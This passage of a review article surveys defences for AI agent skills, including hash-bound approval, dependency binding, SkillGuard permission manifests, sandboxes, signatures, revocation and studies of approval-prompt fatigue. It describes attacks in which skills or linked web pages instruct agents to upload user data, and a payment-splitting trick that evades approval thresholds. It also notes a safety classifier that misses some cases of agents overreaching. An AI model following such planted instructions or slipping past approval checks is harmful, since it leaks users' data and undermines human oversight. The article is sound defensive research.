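2. Before each use, the runtime calculates the hash again.
3. If the two hashes match, the skill loads. Otherwise the runtime withholds it until the user approves the new version.

The second step has to happen at every use, because a check at installation would miss later edits to the local copy, including any the agent made itself. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a design in which a loaded skill cannot change during a session. If the agent tries to edit one, the runtime asks a person to approve the change and logs the skill's hashes from before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill, which someone must verify before the next session.

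The cost is the number of prompts. A user with 30 skills that each change twice a month would face 60 requests a month, most of them for trivial edits. Li and colleagues therefore suggest asking again only when a change exceeds a set threshold. The size of the edit would be a poor threshold, since postmark-mcp needed only one added line to start copying emails. It makes more sense to compare what the two versions can do. If *K*(*v*) is the set of tools, packages and outside addresses that version *v* uses, the runtime asks again whenever

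*K*(new) \ *K*(approved) ≠ ∅

If one update in twenty added something to *K*, the 60 requests would fall to three. But an edit that makes pdf-processing report false invoice totals adds no tool, package or address, so this rule would allow it without a new request. The runtime would also need a scanner or a language model to work out *K*, and either can make mistakes with text that an attacker wrote. For a skill that handles payments, the stricter rule is probably worth the extra requests.

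### Three changes to one approved skill

Suppose a user approves a version of pdf-processing whose SKILL.md links to an online guide for tax forms. The runtime lets the skill contact only the company's document server and the guide's website. The skill's author then publishes a spelling correction. The next update adds an instruction to send every extracted table to an outside address for "format checking". Finally, with the skill unchanged, the owner of the guide's website adds an instruction to the page for agents to upload each finished form.

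| Change | File hash | Consent for significant changes | Network limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | The runtime asks again, needlessly | No prompt; the edit can appear in a list of changes | No effect |
| New network instruction | The runtime asks again | The runtime asks again and can name the new address | Block the upload |
| Linked page changes | No response | No response | Block uploads to other sites, but not to the guide's own site |

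The file hash detects the second change, but its prompt may look exactly like the one for the spelling correction. A user who has approved several harmless corrections may approve this change too. Consent based on capabilities is more useful here because the prompt can show that the skill now requests access to a new address.

Neither kind of approval detects the third change, for the same reason that a hash would have matched throughout AIR's experiment. If the author does not bundle a fixed copy of the guide, the runtime could store a hash of the page, although many web pages change constantly for harmless reasons. Of the three safeguards, only network limits still help, and they fail if the guide's owner is the attacker.

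### Extending approval to dependencies

Zhu and Wang (2026) try to close this gap by tying approval to everything a skill relies on, in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*. In their example, a user authorises a skill to pay one vendor. The skill uses a second skill to make the transfer, and an update to the second one changes the recipient. The first skill's files and signature stay the same, so a hash of its folder would still match.

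The ClosureBound system builds a graph of a skill's files, packages, tools, models, services and other skills, and calculates one hash for the whole graph. The user's approval covers that hash and a maximum permitted effect, such as one payment of a given amount. Just before the payment, the system rebuilds the graph. If anything relevant has changed, it refuses the payment or asks for a new approval, with a list of what was added, removed or altered.

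Pinned dependencies make this much easier, but ClosureBound can detect a change to a remote service only if the service provides trustworthy evidence of its current version. For the tax guide, an organisation would have to reject the link or accept the risk.

Skills also provide little information that a runtime could use to build the graph. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills and found that only 21 of the 526 with bundled files named all of those files in SKILL.md. Another 67 contained links leading outside their own folder. None used a header field to declare dependencies.

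The evidence that ClosureBound works is still theoretical. The two researchers proved its properties under stated assumptions, including that the system finds every relevant dependency, and checked a small reference program against 40 prepared cases. They did not test it with a live agent, so they have not measured how often attacks succeed or how often the agent completes its tasks. Both work for Accentrust, which has not released the program.

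*@skills* (2026), a proposal for distributing skills, rejects pinning. It argues that a skill usually documents a live service, and that freezing the text while the service changes gives "false safety". It recommends that users either follow the provider's current text or maintain their own copy. The objection is reasonable for fast-changing tools, but an outdated instruction usually causes an error that the user can see, whereas a malicious one may go unnoticed. Maintaining a copy is also a form of pinning, with the user responsible for updates.

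### Declarations that a runtime enforces

Version-bound trust ties the user's approval to one version of a skill. It does not narrow the consent gap, because that version can still direct the agent to do anything it can do. Narrowing the gap requires each skill to declare the access it needs and the runtime to block all other access.

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a system and measured its effect. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists its permissions, such as reading files or sending data to a website. Before every tool call, SkillGuard determines which permission the call requires and checks it against the manifest. If the call is a shell command, a small agent first reads the command and any script it runs to infer what they will do. In one test case, a skill for Word documents contained an instruction to run a backup script that would have sent the document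 to an outside server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest did not list permission to send data.

The researchers tested 50 skills from Skill-Inject in three coding agents. The figures show the results without SkillGuard, then with it. The last column is the share of users' own tasks that the agents completed during the contextual attacks.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
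|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 93% → 93% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 98% → 78% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 71% → 71% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87% → 81% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the attacks but used 24.7% more tokens. With it, Codex finished 32 tasks instead of 40, although Pan and colleagues call this loss slight. Gemini CLI lost no tasks but still carried out more than half of the contextual attacks. The researchers also acknowledge that some permissions are too broad. For example, a skill with permission to send data to one website may need a list of allowed addresses for that permission to be a meaningful limit.

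The test also favours SkillGuard because two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean versions of the skills. This resembles a case in which someone tampers with an honest author's skill and leaves the manifest alone. A malicious author would write the manifest too, and could declare that the skill sends data. However, the test also puts SkillGuard at a disadvantage by approving every permission that a manifest declared, when a real user might have refused some.

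Enforcing permissions would probably lead skill authors to declare more of them. Pandey and colleagues cite studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills that found developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Authors of agent skills do the opposite and declare too few, because the list restricts nothing and they lose nothing by leaving a capability off it. Once a missing permission can break a skill, they will have the same reason as app developers to ask for too much. Marketplaces would then have to check for excessive requests as well as false declarations.

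### Sandboxes and proofs

A sandbox can enforce a declaration more firmly than a check on tool calls can, because it also confines a script whose behaviour nobody predicted. For pdf-processing, the runtime could create an environment with read access to the reports folder, write access to an output folder and no network access. A hidden upload in extract.py would then fail even if earlier checks had missed it.

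*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, asks whether the skills in a session should share a sandbox or each have their own. Sharing is simpler, but it combines the skills' access. If the pdf-processing skill can read payslips and an email skill can use the network, a malicious script in either could send the payslips out. Separate sandboxes need more memory and some way to pass files between skills. They also offer little protection when a skill legitimately needs to edit any file in a large project.

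*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that assigns each resource one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) and analyses a skill's files to see whether the skill could exceed the levels it declares. Bhardwaj proves that, within his model, a skill that passes cannot exceed its declared levels. He also proves that skills cannot gain extra authority from one another if their environment grants access only through explicit permissions. A shell with the user's full privileges does not meet that condition, and runtime enforcement is so far only a design.

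SkillFortify raised no false alarms on a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills that Bhardwaj compiled himself, and its score implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones. The part of the analysis that traces how information flows through a skill found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj reports this in the abstract but claims the opposite in the introduction. The guarantee would be valuable in a runtime that met its conditions, but a skill can do harm while staying within what it declares. For example, a skill that declares network access and file reading can use them to steal a report.

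### How carefully do people read prompts?

Each of these systems leaves some decisions to the user, and users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, and Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern safe commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which suggests that they do read some requests.

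Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't protecting their own projects, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing these prompts, so independent replication would make the findings more convincing.

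Other studies support the same conclusion with weaker evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, with some reports in both groups. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail in general.

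*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved. But they also took longer, which makes it less likely that they had stopped reading. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from answering a permission prompt.

Mobile phones are the usual historical comparison. Li and colleagues say that overly detailed prompts led early Android users to approve everything unread, but they cite no study for this. Until version 6.0 in 2015, Android showed an app's permissions as a single list that the user had to accept before installation. Early Android therefore illustrates the risk of broad grants at least as much as the risk of detailed prompts. A skill that the user approves once at installation repeats that design.

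### Frequent prompts or broad grants?

People who tire of permission prompts tend to grant broader permissions instead. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every Python program, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off. A broad permission of this kind let the malicious backup script in the PowerPoint demonstration run unnoticed.

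Reducing the number of prompts helps only a little on its own. Anthropic's figures suggest that if a runtime showed ten prompts in a session instead of sixty, and the dangerous command was still among them, the chance of a refusal would rise from about 5% to 17%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation of tired users, finding that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

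The same paper tests approvals that cover a specific effect, such as a payment, instead of a command. The agents completed all 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the result shows that the method need not disrupt work, but not that people would decide well. The attack always succeeded when the agent split a large payment into small ones, each below the amount that required approval, but a limit on the total blocked it every time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that an approval prompt could show whether the user will be able to undo the action.

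Another option is to let software answer most of the prompts. In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) described screening by risk as the only approach that promised both few interruptions and high security, and said no product used it. Claude Code's auto mode now screens this way, sending risky actions to a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far.

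These tests did not involve malicious skills, and the results may not carry over to them, because the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. It can read a harmful script that the agent wrote itself, since the script appears in an earlier call, but if extract.py came with the skill, the classifier may receive only the command that starts it. That command does at least reach the classifier, because auto mode ignores rules that approve every Python program.

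### Signatures, protected files and recall

With publisher signatures, an author signs the hash of a skill with a private key, and the runtime checks the signature before installing or updating the skill. An attacker who takes over a repository cannot sign a harmful version without also stealing the key. Li and colleagues would combine signatures with checks on publishers' identities, which they expect to prevent typosquatting. But a real person can still register a misleading name and sign skills under it, so a marketplace would also have to refuse names that resemble existing ones. Signatures also don't reveal the intentions of an author who seems honest, and they don't cover web pages or packages outside the signed folder. Some of this is already practical, as Li and colleagues cite a curated registry that scans and signs skills before distributing them.

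To protect memory and settings files, a runtime can make them read-only during normal work and ask the user before any change. A simpler version records a checksum of each file and warns the user when the file no longer matches. Li and colleagues expect this to cause little disruption because few skills have a good reason to edit such files. This is probably more true of settings files than of AGENTS.md, which programmers and their agents may edit for ordinary reasons. A prompt about AGENTS.md would have to show the added line and name the skill that was active at the time.

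Revocation needs the most new machinery, because the specification has no channel for it. A workable version might run as follows:

1. The marketplace publishes a signed list of withdrawn skills, identified by hash and publisher.
2. The runtime downloads the list regularly and compares it with the installed copies.
3. If it finds a match, it disables the skill, tells the user and explains what the skill may have done.

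Listing the hash alone would not be enough, because adding a single space to a copy changes its hash. Listing the publisher as well would catch altered copies from the same account, but not the 413 forks in the TrojanPony campaign, which belonged to other accounts. Someone must also decide who may withdraw a skill, because a mistake would disable a legitimate skill on many machines at once.

### Who can act now?

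| Remedy | Users and organisations today | Runtime developers | Common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to content | Install from a reviewed copy and turn off automatic updates | Compare hashes at every use | State which version an approval covers |
| Enforced declarations | Add checks through hooks | Block undeclared actions | Define permissions that every runtime must enforce |
| Sandboxing | Turn it on and restrict addresses | Make it the default | Require skills to list files and addresses |
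| Pinned dependencies | Refuse skills with open versions | Require a lockfile | Make lockfiles compulsory |
| Signatures | Prefer registries that sign | Check signatures | Agree on one format |
| Protected files | Track changes to them | Ask before edits | Not needed |
| Revocation | Keep an inventory and remove copies centrally | Check a list of withdrawn skills | Define the list and the identifiers |

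An organisation can do more than an individual because it can give employees a single approved source of skills. It can copy a reviewed version of each skill into its own repository, record the hash and block installation from anywhere else. SkillGuard works entirely through hooks that coding agents already support, which shows that enforcement need not wait for runtime makers. Someone would still have to write and maintain a manifest for each skill. An individual with an hour to spend would probably do best to turn on the sandbox and delete broad approval rules.

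Current products partly tie trust to specific versions, but mostly for MCP servers and plug-ins. Cursor, for example, renews its approval prompts, and plug-in marketplaces pin commits. MCPShield, described by Bhardwaj, keeps a lockfile of hashes for MCP configurations. For skills, even TanStack Intent's list of allowed skills does not lock their contents.

Changes to the skill format are still at the proposal stage. Pandey and colleagues found four proposals in the standard's own repository to add header fields for environment access, credentials, capabilities and required permissions. *SKILL.md format specification with native Agent UI dashboard support*, by kovtcharov, proposes permissions such as "filesystem:read" for GAIA, AMD's agent software, and a top security tier for skills that carry a code signature. If each runtime has its own list of permissions, skill authors will have to declare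 the same ones several times, and a skill that is confined in one runtime may run freely in another.

The confusion over allowed-tools shows that new fields would not be enough. Li and colleagues want the standard to define what a runtime must do with each security field and to include tests of whether it does. The Agentic AI Foundation could adopt such rules, but its members build their runtimes independently, and the rules would protect only users of runtimes that followed them.
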